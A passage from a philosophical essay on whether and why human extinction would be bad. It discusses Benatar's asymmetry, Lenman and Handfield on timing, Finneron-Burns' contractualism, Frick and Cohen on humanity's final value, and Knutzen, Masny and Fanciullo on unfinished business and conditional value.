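Neutrality implies that extinction is not better than the dull future, which only adds two lives worth living. The mixed future is plausibly better than the dull one, because Cara gains 4 and Beth loses only 2. So extinction can't be better than the mixed future, since it would then be better than the dull one too. Yet the mixed future only adds one happy life and one miserable life, the combination that Holtug thought must be bad.

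The same reasoning works for larger numbers, within limits. Suppose 100 people will live in the future, 99 of them at 5 and one at −10. Their total welfare is 485, whereas the same people at 1 each would have a total of 100. If we compare outcomes containing the same people by adding up their welfare, the future with the miserable person is better than the dull one. Since extinction is not better than the dull future, it is not better than this one either. But if 30 people were at 5 and 70 were at −10, the total would be −550, and this reasoning would not rule out extinction being better. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore still needs a forecast of how good people's lives will be, as a defender of the total view does. Unlike that defender, they can't say that the happy lives in a future would make survival better than extinction, however good the forecast.

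The reply also assumes that Cara's happiness can make up for Beth's misery. If Beth's life is one of prolonged torture, those who share Crisp's doubt that happiness can outweigh such suffering will not accept this assumption. Others may object that the mixed future does not compensate *Beth*, who gets only the misery.

Compensation is easier to understand within a single life, and Frick illustrates it with a professional tennis player deciding whether to play a public match against an amateur. Losing would be very embarrassing, and winning would bring him no glory. He will certainly lose a few points, but this is no reason to refuse, provided he wins enough points to win the match. If he has another reason to play, such as raising money for charity, he should play. Similarly, Frick thinks the good things in a child's life can cancel out the bad things without being a reason to create the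 child. According to Frick, McMahan finds this "strikingly ad hoc", since good things in an existing person's life can both cancel out bad things and give us a reason to act. Frick answers that the difference follows from his explanation of why we have no reason to create happy people. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the explanation that Chappell criticises.

Greedy neutrality stops the asymmetry from making extinction desirable, but it also implies that a disaster that harms the living and ends humanity may be no worse than survival. Defenders of the asymmetry who rely on greedy neutrality can't accept the first result and dismiss the second as a mathematical trick.

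### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar thinks humanity should die out, and he argues for it from a different asymmetry. It concerns pain and pleasure, which nearly every life contains, instead of miserable and happy lives. He compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
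| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

By "good" in the right-hand column, Benatar means better than the pain in the left-hand column, and by "not bad" he means no worse than the pleasure there. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing when it comes to pain, while existing has no advantage when it comes to pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm overall, even if the life is blissful except for one pinprick. He thinks people should accept the table because it best explains other views they hold, such as Narveson's asymmetry, and why they feel no sorrow about empty planets.

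In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that it would be better if humans became extinct, and better if this happened sooner. He envisions people ceasing to have children, with as little suffering as possible for those who remained. Critics have claimed that his view commits him to endorsing suicide or killing off the species, but Draper finds his denials persuasive. Thinking it is better never to begin a life doesn't require thinking it is better to end one.

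Thaddeus Metz objects that we can't reach Benatar's conclusion without knowing how much pain and pleasure a life contains. Benatar replies that the amounts don't matter, because existing has no advantage for the pleasure to contribute to. That follows if we accept his reading of the table, but Ben Bradley disputes that reading. He argues that if pleasure is good in the sense of being better than its absence, then its absence must be worse. Benatar answers that pleasure is better than its absence only when there is someone who would be deprived of it. This makes the table consistent, but it leaves open why the absence of pain can be good when there is no one to enjoy it. Benatar says that we judge the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would have existed. But if we judged the absence of pleasure the same way, it would seem to be worse than having the pleasure.

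Mogensen objects to the last step of the argument, as he does with Holtug. He compares three possibilities for Davina: never existing, a life with welfare of 1 in each of two periods, and a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. Benatar says that a life containing no pain would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. So never existing is not better for Davina than the life with 1 in each period. But the life with 5 and −1 seems better than that one, because the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. Never existing therefore can't be better for her than the life with 5 and −1, even though that life includes some pain. Benatar could resist by denying that pleasure can make up for even minor pain within a life, but he would then have to say that people are wrong to put up with an injection before a wonderful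 holiday. Brown also argues that Benatar's remark about painless lives leads him to implausible conclusions.

Draper accepts all four cells and still denies that it is better never to have existed. On this view, pain is bad whether or not the person exists, but pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have an exceptionally happy life. By the standards that apply if she exists, her life is better than never existing, because her pleasure has value and far outweighs her pain. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain is still bad, so never existing is better. Draper sees no good reason to favour either set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable. Someone could accept the table and still reject this treatment of the two standards, but Draper's approach has the advantage of not implying that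 a wonderful life is a misfortune.

Benatar's argument also doesn't establish what makes the world better. Draper points out that Benatar asks only whether coming into existence is better or worse *for the person*, and neither affirms nor denies that a happy life makes the world better. If the argument succeeded, it would show that coming into existence harms every new person. To conclude that extinction would be impartially better, Benatar would also have to show that no value in human lives outweighs those harms. Draper believes that there are impersonal reasons in favour of happy lives, and Benatar's table gives no reason to disregard them.

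## Whether the date of the end matters if no one is owed existence

Someone who thinks that a missing happy life is no loss may still care when humanity ends. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the date doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view, but that it matters to particular generations, because they want successors. His argument about timing goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity will end at some time, so some generation has to be the last.
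2. Being the last generation is a misfortune, but every possible history contains it, and the date only determines who suffers it.
3. A long history isn't better than a short one just because it is long.
4. The extra people who would live if the end came later don't make the world better by living.
5. So, from an impersonal point of view, an earlier end is no worse than a later one.

In *A good exit*, Handfield quotes Lenman as saying that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes "no very obvious difference" when these misfortunes happen, given that they will happen sometime.

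One objection to the third step is that people often think of humanity as young, and dying young is a tragedy. Lenman replies that a species has no childhood in the sense that a person does. Whether today will seem to have been humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humans last. We could say that humanity had died too soon if history had a goal that it would be tragic to miss, but Lenman thinks very few people now believe in one.

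Handfield supports this step by comparing two species. One has about as many members as New York City has people, and soon dies out. The other has only as many members as Swindon has people but lasts far longer, so the same number of individuals live in total. Their lives are equally good. He sees no reason to prefer either history. A defender of the total view would agree, because total wellbeing is the same in both.

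### The step that a defender of the total view rejects

An earlier end usually means fewer lives. Suppose each generation's lives have a value of 60 by themselves, and another 40 if a later generation carries on its projects.

| | Generations 1 to 9 | Generation 10 | Generation 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends after generation 10 | 100 each | 60 | Never exists |
| Humanity ends after generation 11 | 100 each | 100 | 60 |

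The later end saves generation 10 from a loss of 40, but generation 11 then suffers the same loss. If we ignore which generation is which, the shorter history has nine generations at 100 and one at 60, while the longer has ten at 100 and one at 60. The only difference is an extra generation at 100. On the total view, this is an improvement of 100, and Lenman's conclusion follows only if the extra generation is no improvement.

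So the argument depends on its fourth step, which a defender of the total view will reject. That humanity must end sometime supports the argument much less than it seems to. It ensures that the last generation's loss appears in both histories and cancels out, but it doesn't establish what the additional lives are worth. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, finds the same disagreement over the case for more lives, which people who accept the intuition of neutrality reject. Lenman's argument shows what follows for the date of extinction if they are right, but it gives no new reason to think they are.

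The date also matters to particular people. In the table, generation 10 is better off if there is a generation 11. Lenman compares the dismay we would feel at imminent extinction to that of people who had planned to have children and find that they can't. They have lost something important, even though no child has lost anything by not being born. Likewise, the end of humanity can be bad for the people who face it even if no one has a claim to be born.

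Lenman thinks wanting successors who will think about us and our work can be a virtuous part of an ethical life. But the wish should give way if those successors would suffer badly, and he regards it as pathological to be willing to have children no matter how they are likely to fare.

Handfield points out that reasons of this kind always favour delay. If generation 10 has successors, it benefits, and the people who become the last generation instead are no worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Generation 11 then has the same reason to want a generation 12. Every generation could therefore have a good reason to put off the end, even if no date were impersonally better than any other.

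### Tomorrow or in a million years

Suppose everyone dies painlessly in their sleep, either tomorrow night or in a million years, and the population is the same size at both dates. Either way, billions of people die early and leave their work unfinished. If a generation takes 25 years, the later date allows 40,000 more generations.

Lenman can say that we have strong reasons to hope for the later date, since we would lose from the earlier one. But the people alive in a million years would have equally strong reasons to hope for a different date, and he sees no obvious impersonal reason to side with us. Many people will find this hard to believe, because they think it would be very bad if humanity ended tomorrow, and not just for those who die.

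Our own interest in when humanity ends may be distorting our judgement, so it helps to compare two remote dates, such as one million and two million years from now. Suppose ending at the earlier date would also spare somebody a headache. If the last generation's loss is equally bad at either date, and the extra 40,000 generations count for nothing, the earlier end is better because it avoids the headache. Lenman could avoid this conclusion by saying the two histories are incommensurate, but he would then face Broome's objection that this sort of neutrality also cancels out harms much worse than headaches.

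A few people do seem indifferent to when humanity ends. Trisel reports a symposium at which a speaker compared the Earth's 4.5 billion years to a flight once around the world. The economist Lester Thurow responded that he didn't care whether man stayed on the plane for another eight feet or for another three times around. On that scale, eight feet is about 270 years and three times around is 13.5 billion years. Someone with Lenman's generation-centred reasons could want humanity to last the 270 years and be indifferent to nearly all the time after that.

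People who do mind losing the million years would presumably mind much less if those years were going to be miserable. This suggests that they care about the lives people would lead, and not only about our wish for successors. But they need not be concerned with total happiness. The philosopher Owen Clifton notes in an abstract published by Queen's University that a dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a utopia, yet failing to postpone extinction seems terrible only if it means losing the utopia. So someone can reject Lenman's fourth step without accepting the total view.

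Trisel accepts Lenman's impersonal claim but doubts that people need successors as much as Lenman supposes. Writers and artists may want posterity to remember them, but Trisel doubts that people who deliver the mail or look after hospital patients care whether they leave a trace lasting thousands of years. He is probably right about many of them, and this weakens Lenman's position. If a whole generation didn't mind being the last, it would have no generation-centred reason to delay the end, and it is hard to see what other reason it could have on Lenman's view.

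### Finneron-Burns on who can object

Lenman's claim about timing concerns which outcomes are better. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks instead what could make it *wrong* to cause or allow human extinction. She considers four possible reasons:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
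4. People would suffer various kinds of psychological trauma.

She accepts only the reasons that concern pain, death and psychological trauma, because she starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that he restricts the grounds for rejecting a principle. Objections have to come from individuals and can't appeal to impersonal values.

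The loss of civilisation is therefore not a reason in itself, though anyone it would devastate could object on her own behalf. The people who would never be born can't object. Finneron-Burns argues that taking someone's standpoint into account means considering the burdens a principle would impose on them. If a principle allows us not to create a person, and we don't, nobody exists to bear a burden. She adds that existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, rather than one of those interests.

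This account still condemns most realistic forms of extinction, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill billions of people who don't want to die. But the victims could object equally to a disaster that left some survivors. Handfield makes a similar point about famine and war. We have reason to spare people these things whether or not they are the last people, so this is not a reason to make humanity last longer. In Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone, Finneron-Burns can object to the deaths of the last 80 million and to the despair of anyone who sees the end coming, but not to the loss of the billion years that might have followed, which was Parfit's main concern.

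### Whether existence can be good for someone without being better for them

Beard and Kaczmarek object that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, since they also have an interest in receiving benefits. They borrow from one of Parfit's last papers the idea that if we create someone with a good life, her existence is *good* for her, even though it isn't *better* for her than never existing. If we don't create her, nothing bad happens to her, but we pass over an outcome that would have been good for her.

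In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that an act can be good for people even if it doesn't make them better off than they would have been. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert a nuclear exchange during a false alarm in the Cold War. Many people now alive would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they can't be better off than they would have been. Yet it seems reasonable for them to be grateful to him, and the obvious explanation is that what he did was good for them.

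They also appeal to miserable lives. If a life being bad for the person who lives it can count against creating her, it seems arbitrary to deny that its being good for her can ever count in favour.

Finneron-Burns can reply, in line with McMahan's idea of a complainant, that only the miserable person would exist to object. Beard and Kaczmarek think this begs the question, because it assumes that only burdens count. They may be right, but their own argument needs the opposite assumption, that a benefit nobody misses can give someone a complaint. They admit that their arguments couldn't force a contractualist like Finneron-Burns to change her mind, but they do show that her conclusion doesn't follow from contractualism alone.

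Finneron-Burns also worries that if possible people had claims to be born, nearly everything we do would be wrong, since nearly everything we do affects who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that existing people's claims can take priority. This avoids the problem, but much then depends on how strong the priority is. If even a slight burden on an existing person could override a possible person's claim, such claims would hardly ever be decisive, since keeping humanity going always burdens someone. If the priority were much weaker, a couple who would simply rather not have children might owe their possible child a justification, which most people who find the asymmetry attractive would deny.

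### What the living might owe the dead

If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see who could object on Finneron-Burns's account. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that even a unanimous decision would wrong the people who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

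In the main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff does seem to have wronged Michael, and this wrong doesn't depend on anyone's claim to be born. In the case of extinction, too, the complaint belongs to people who actually existed.

Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the argument assumes without support that existence is a benefit. She also denies that we betray our ancestors' trust, since we never agreed to anything. She doesn't think her neighbours would betray her if she gave them a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they spent it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours would betray her, though perhaps with adequate justification, because the duty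 comes from the sacrifice and not from an agreement.

The liver example is persuasive partly because Jeff wastes almost the whole gift. Most people who made sacrifices for posterity, by contrast, have already done their descendants a great deal of good. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom may have achieved what he wanted, even if his great-great-grandchildren decide to be the last generation. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that a sacrifice becomes still more worthwhile if more people benefit, since they regard this as a matter of degree. But they also accept that the dead can't oblige us to give up more than they gave up themselves, and for many people, having children they didn't want might well be too much to ask.

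### Bad for some people, or bad for the world

Handfield thinks extinction is bad chiefly for the final generations, because it cuts their projects short, and he goes further than Lenman in saying who these people are. By "the last generation" he means everyone who would lose a significant amount in this way, which could include several ordinary generations. He says that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's. The loss is important to others as well as to those who suffer it, since any impartial observer with a little benevolence would want their projects to succeed.

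Unlike Lenman's argument about timing, Handfield's doesn't require us to deny that extra lives add value. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the world is better if it contains more people whose lives are good enough. But it is then hard to see why the last generation's loss should be the main one. On the earlier figures, if the end came tomorrow instead of in a million years, the present generation would lose 40, and the world would lose 40,000 generations worth 100 each, or 4 million in total. The last generation's loss would be the main one only if additional lives added very little value, or if the future were already bleak.

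Handfield expects the future to become bleak eventually, because every habitable place will become hostile to life. Suppose the next generation's lives would have a value of −50, no later generation would do any better, and each generation would still gain 40 from having successors. People would have a strong reason of their own to have children, but each new generation would make the world worse by 10. Even someone who thinks that nobody is owed existence can object to creating such miserable lives. Handfield suspects that people in this position may be slow to recognise that it is time to stop, because they would be the ones giving up successors.

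## The view that humanity has value as a whole

Lenman and Handfield look for what would be bad about extinction mainly in the lives of the people who would face it. Other philosophers think humanity itself is valuable. If they are right, its end could be a loss even if nobody has a claim to be born and the last generation doesn't mind being the last.

### Keeping humanity without maximising its numbers

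In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick argues that humanity has final value and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. As Mogensen explains the argument, humanity is valuable because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and responding properly to a thing's value involves caring whether it continues to exist. If a visitor praised a cathedral but didn't mind hearing that it would burn down that night, we would doubt that she meant the praise.

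This gives us a reason to want humanity to last, but not to want as many people as possible. Suppose humanity will exist for 1,000 centuries, with either 10 billion or 20 billion people in each, all equally well off. If their lives are worth living, the total view implies that the larger population is twice as good. Humanity survives equally long in both cases, so on Frick's view its final value gives us no reason to prefer the larger population. Mogensen thinks this matches what most people care about, since they want humanity to go on and on but don't want the Earth to hold as many people as it can support.

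Frick's view also casts doubt on Lenman's claim that a long history isn't better than a short one just because it is long. If a species can be worth keeping for its own sake, we have a reason to prefer the longer-lived of Handfield's two species, even though both have the same total number of members. Handfield sees no such reason, and the example won't persuade anyone who thinks of a species as just a large number of individuals.

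Frick says that humanity's value gives us reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". If our descendants' lives were not worth living, he thinks, the reason to keep humanity going would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled".

Frick needs humanity to have final value because, on his account of the asymmetry, the happiness of future people is no reason to create them. Mogensen doubts that this account fits so easily with humanity's final value. Humanity can survive only if new people are born, and if adding happy people is neutral in Broome's greedy sense, that neutrality could cancel out the good of humanity's survival. Frick may be able to avoid this if he is right that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which others are available. Otherwise he can say that survival is good in some respect, but not that it is better overall.

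### Cohen's bias towards existing things

Frick's proposal resembles a more general view that G. A. Cohen defends in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). Cohen supports "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something more valuable, though a large enough improvement could justify a replacement. This isn't political conservatism, since he thinks unjust social arrangements are not worth conserving.

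Suppose a museum can acquire a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one it already has. If the curators happily make the exchange, Cohen thinks they mistreat the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", because they care about how much beauty the museum contains and not about the statue itself. Frick makes a similar complaint about treating people as containers for welfare.

Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it for its relation to oneself. Someone may refuse to exchange her grandmother's chipped teapot for a better one because it was her grandmother's, but nobody else has that reason to keep it. If we value humanity only because it is ours, we have a reason to want it to survive, but an impartial observer might not share that reason. Cohen's discussion of the first kind of valuing is therefore more relevant to whether humanity's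 survival would make the world better.

He thought his view was incompatible with always trying to bring about the most value. Mogensen replies that this doesn't follow, because we can rank whole histories partly by how long the valuable things in them last. A history in which the old statue survives could then be better than one in which a finer statue replaces it.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds a gap in Cohen's argument. Even if we should care about a valuable thing and not only about its value, it doesn't follow that we should refuse to exchange it. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquire another of her dresses, which is equally valuable for the same reason. You may care about such dresses for their own sake, but it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than someone who loses one ten-dollar bill and finds another.

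This matters less for extinction than for statues. If an asteroid kills everyone, nothing better takes humanity's place, so Frick needs only the claim that we have reason to keep a valuable thing when nothing will replace it. Cohen's stronger claim becomes important if successors could take our place.

Nebel raises another objection, which also applies to the weaker claim. A sandcastle or a chalk drawing on the pavement can be valuable for its own sake, but we have no reason to preserve it for as long as possible. He prefers a conservatism that covers only valuable things *for which* life can go well or badly, and bases our reason to preserve them on concern for their good. This includes people but not statues, and it includes humanity only if something could be good for humanity over and above being good for particular people. If nothing can, Nebel's version gives us reason to keep existing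 people alive but not to create the next generation.

### Particular things, kinds of thing and things that cannot last

The existence of other intelligent beings affects these views differently depending on whether we value humanity as a particular thing or as an example of a kind.

A perfect replica of a statue doesn't make the original less worth protecting, nor does it undo the loss if vandals smash the original. Similarly, if the value lies in this particular species, with its actual history, we would have just as much reason to keep it going even if exact copies of us existed elsewhere.

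But sometimes we value a kind of thing and don't mind which examples of it exist. Nebel suggests that we value sensory pleasures in this way. We would happily exchange one pleasant sensation for a slightly better one, but it would be a pity if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, even if they gained greater intellectual pleasures. If we value humanity only as an example of beings who can reason, love and act morally, that kind would survive our extinction as long as such beings existed somewhere else.

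Frick's comparison of humanity to great works of art suggests that he values a particular thing, but another species could have the capacities he mentions. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we take the word "humanity" to mean depends on what we value about humans, so a dictionary definition can't settle the matter.

Impermanence is a smaller problem for either version. People who restore a fresco know that the wall will fall down one day, but they still have a reason to keep the fresco for as long as it can last in good condition. Likewise, a reason to preserve humanity doesn't depend on its being able to last forever.

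The exceptions are things that are supposed to be brief. Cohen says that it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear, and part of the charm of a sandcastle may be that the tide will take it. Humanity doesn't seem to be like that, since nobody values it for its eventual end and there is no time by which it ought to be over. Still, Nebel thinks that we would have no reason to maintain a sandcastle even if making it permanent wouldn't reduce its value. If so, defenders of Frick's view have to explain why humanity is more like the fresco than the sandcastle, and humanity's final value isn't enough to explain this.

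### Whether humanity deserves to be conserved

A thing can be valuable in some ways without being valuable on the whole. Cohen's conservatism applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and Mogensen isn't sure that humanity is. Suppose the future would contain so much suffering that extinction would be better on the total view. A species that would produce that much suffering may not be valuable on the whole, in which case Cohen's conservatism wouldn't give us a reason to keep humanity going.

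Mogensen cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Nozick thought humanity had lost its worthy status. On Mogensen's reading, Nozick meant that it no longer makes sense to value humanity as we might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. But the victims and the people who risked their lives to hide them belonged to humanity as much as the murderers did. It is hard to see why the murderers' crimes should settle everyone else's standing. Nozick's remark is more convincing as a warning against counting only humanity's best qualities when we ask whether it is worth keeping.

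Our treatment of other species is a more awkward problem for a conservative. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as animals did in the five great mass extinctions. Human activity could cause losses on the same scale within about three hundred years. Writers on AI sometimes warn that machines far more intelligent than us could leave us as vulnerable to them as other living things now are to us. Mogensen points out that we already pose this kind of threat to other living things.

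New species may eventually replace as many as are lost. Today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid impact that caused the last mass extinction, and plants are now forming new species unusually fast. This might satisfy someone who cares only about diversity, but conservatives care about the species that already exist. If each of these also has final value, humanity's value has to be weighed against theirs. That is an argument for humans to live less destructively, and it becomes an argument for human extinction only if they can't or won't.

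### Important business

Frick adapted Jonathan Bennett's remark about deploring a lack of happiness, but Bennett had a different reason for wanting humanity to continue. Although he didn't think the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, he thought an early end would be a pity because human history has been exciting and some of its "long-term endeavours" are unfinished. He suggested we might even have a duty to finish "important business", though in the end he regarded his attitude as a personal preference.

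Knutzen tries to turn this preference into a reason that other people could accept. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, but people later went from discovering cells to editing genes in less than four centuries. On Knutzen's view, extinction now would be bad partly because it would cut off developments that have barely begun.

He distinguishes two kinds of value that a human activity can have:

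- An activity has *perpetuation-value* if it is good for it to continue. Art is an example. It has no obvious goal, and Picasso reportedly said on leaving the Lascaux cave that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years".
- An activity has *progress-value* if it is good to complete it or get closer to completing it. Science is an example, because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature and we can tell that we are getting closer.

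Scheffler's account mainly concerns perpetuation-value. He thinks people want the things they value to last, and Knutzen objects that endless cultural stagnation would satisfy this wish just as well. The idea of unfinished business requires progress toward a goal worth reaching, because being partway there is no reason to continue if there is nothing good about reaching it.

Knutzen doesn't think that justice gives us a reason to keep humanity going. We ought to make sure that nobody goes hungry, but that is a reason to feed whoever exists, much as Frick's reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing. By contrast, finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for there to be people in the first place. Knutzen agrees that hunger is more urgent, which is why many readers will find this backwards, but an urgent reason to improve people's lives needn't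 be a reason to create more people.

To answer the natural objection that progress is good only because it makes people better off, Knutzen compares two futures in which everyone is equally well off, but people discover a unified theory of the physical forces only in the first. He thinks the first future is more *meaningful*, and he doesn't just mean that it contains more meaningful lives. Even after all progress had stopped, people could still have meaningful lives full of friendship and art, but humanity's history as a whole would have stopped developing in interesting ways.

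Knutzen also considers an objection to valuing a pattern in history for its own sake. If people all over the world held up lights that formed a beautiful pattern visible only from space, and nobody ever saw it or got anything out of taking part, this would be pointless. He replies that science isn't like that, because people care about it, take part in it and aim at something worthwhile. This explains why science isn't pointless, but it is less clear that it explains how progress could add value beyond what it does for the people involved. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters could say that the more meaningful future merely makes a better story.

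Although Knutzen speaks of humanity's business, he doesn't think that humanity must have value beyond that of individual people. He compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes. The early runners share in the victory though they don't live to see it, and a runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is valuable apart from its members. The value of finishing doesn't depend on which people carry the baton, and if it doesn't depend on which team finishes either, then another civilisation that already understood nature might have completed humanity's business.

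### Masny on collective meaning

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, asks what would follow if a meaningful history resembled a meaningful life. He relies on Susan Wolf's account, on which a person's life has meaning if she cares about and actively engages in worthwhile projects. Masny doesn't try to prove that collective meaning exists, but argues that if it works this way, Knutzen is wrong about three things.

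The view that humanity has value as a whole need not imply that our reasons to continue would run out if we completed science. Wolf's examples of meaningful lives include those of Cézanne and Mother Teresa as well as Einstein. If humanity's history can likewise gain meaning from art and from making the world better, some of its projects have no end. The builders of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona may finish it after more than 140 years, but there will still be other buildings to design. People will also have to keep upholding the laws against slavery for as long as there are people.

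Masny also denies that humanity must already have started a project to have a reason of this kind to survive. Knutzen holds that if our species had never taken on any projects with a goal, it would have had no unfinished business and no such reason to avoid extinction. But Wolf thinks that someone whose life is meaningless has a reason to change it. If an aimless twenty-year-old dies, it is sad partly because she might have found something worth doing. Similarly, a species that had not yet pursued any goals would have a reason to survive if it could expect to take up something worthwhile later.

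The third disagreement is about time. Knutzen criticises the total view for treating time like space, so that one enormous generation could be better than a trillion successive ones. He thinks unfinished business is essentially historical. Masny compares two futures in which equally many people complete science with the same effort. In one, billions of people do it in fifty years. In the other, it takes five thousand years, with fewer people working at any one time. He thinks these futures are about equally meaningful. We would normally expect a longer future to contain more progress, but that is because science takes time, just as fitting in trillions of happy lives does.

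If Masny is right, the appeal to meaning is much closer to the total view than Knutzen intended. On both views, what humanity could still achieve or enjoy would matter, and extinction would be the loss of that opportunity. Knutzen could reject the comparison between histories and lives, but then, as Masny says, he would need a different account of what makes a history meaningful.

### An end after the business is done

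Most reasons for wanting humanity to survive apply at any date, so extinction always seems to come too soon. But Knutzen says that if humanity completed everything worth completing, there would be "no disvalue in extinction" of the kind he describes. Suppose it will take 10,000 years to understand nature as well as anyone can. Extinction after 5,000 years would leave that work unfinished, but whether it came after 10,001 years or a billion would make no difference in this respect.

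Impermanence is then no threat, provided there is enough time. But this view would be absurd as a complete theory of why extinction is bad. It would imply that once the last physics paper was published, it wouldn't matter if everyone died the next day, even though they would still have friends and children and wouldn't want to die. Knutzen offers the view only as part of the explanation, and he is inclined to think that creating happy people is also good to some degree.

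Some views that value achievement even imply that humanity's ending could be an improvement. Mogensen discusses *perfectionism*, which values excellence in things like art, science and sport. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who develops the view, finds averaging excellence more plausible than adding it up. Francis Ford Coppola had made *The Godfather*, its first sequel, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* by 1979, and Mogensen suggests that his career might have been a greater achievement if he had then retired to make wine. His later films contain achievements, but they fall below the standard he had set. Similarly, a comfortable humanity that had long since done its best work could lessen its overall achievement by continuing.

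Hurka also suggests that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and that each repetition is worth less. Unless the number of possible achievements is very large, humanity would eventually run out of new ones. Still, it would be strange to regret a thousand years of happy lives because nobody in them was as good as Shakespeare. The Coppola example seems relevant to how we judge a career, but much less to whether it is good for people to live.

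Masny's version makes it harder for humanity to reach an acceptable end, because art and the work of keeping societies decent are never complete. But Wolf thinks we should want *enough* meaning in our lives, not necessarily as much as possible. Masny notes that the same could be true of humanity, though it is an open question when its history would be meaningful enough.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we have obligations to past people, who made sacrifices for a future that we could cut short. This may look like another version of unfinished business, but Knutzen doubts that we have such obligations and thinks that his own view doesn't need them. The two views also differ about whether the work could ever be finished. Science might be completed, but every generation that makes sacrifices for posterity gives the next one a new reason to continue. If this reason were strong enough to require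 each generation to have successors, no generation could choose to be the last without wronging someone, though it would do no wrong if the end were unavoidable.

### A future of misery

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to all views on which humanity's survival has value besides the welfare of future people. He counts Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard among their defenders. He begins with a choice between extinction and a future in which people keep being born forever but all have miserable lives. Extinction is clearly better. So if humanity has a value of its own, that value can't outweigh endless misery.

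Fanciullo then asks how great this value is. He compares a future in which every life is barely worth living with one in which every life is barely *not* worth living, and imagines moving from one to the other by changing one life at a time. To use made-up figures, suppose there will be 1,000 more people, each with a welfare of either 1 or −1, that humanity's survival has an extra value of 100, and that extinction has a value of 0.

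| Lives at 1 | Lives at −1 | Total welfare | With an extra 100 | With an extra 100 only if total welfare isn't negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 | −2 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | −1,000 |

If the future with 499 good lives isn't better than extinction, then changing one life from barely good to barely bad was enough to cancel humanity's special value, which makes that value look tiny. If it is better, there must be some later point at which survival stops being better. In the table, that point is 450 good lives, but only because we chose the number 100. Fanciullo doesn't see what could justify any particular answer.

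A defender might reply that survival and extinction are incommensurate over part of the range. Fanciullo illustrates this with Parfit's question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was, and one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have changed that. Similarly, a slightly worse future might still be neither better nor worse than extinction. But if the future in which every life is bad is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a point at which futures stop being incommensurate with it and become worse. Fanciullo thinks any choice of this point would be equally arbitrary.

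This part of the argument shows that defenders of humanity's final value haven't told us how much it is worth. That is a gap in their view, but not a reason to think the value is zero. Anyone who values two different things has to weigh them against each other, and hardly anyone can give an exact rate. We can't say how many headaches it would be worth enduring to save a Rembrandt, but it doesn't follow that the painting's beauty has no value of its own.

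A more serious problem is that, with an extra value of 100 in the table, survival is better than extinction even when 549 of the 1,000 people have lives that are worse than nothing. Part of the justification to those 549 people would be that this future kept the species going. Frick objects that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, but his own view would seem to treat these people as a means of keeping humanity in existence.

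### Conditional value and rational activity

Frick can avoid this result if a bad enough future would *cancel* humanity's special value instead of outweighing it. Fanciullo's *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) draws this distinction between "outright" and "conditional" value views. On an outright view, humanity's survival has its extra value however badly people's lives go. On a conditional view, it has that value only if some condition is met, such as that total welfare isn't negative. The last column of the table shows a conditional view. Fanciullo previously thought that such views faced serious problems, but he now argues that many of them escape the recent objections entirely, though they still face a challenge of their own.

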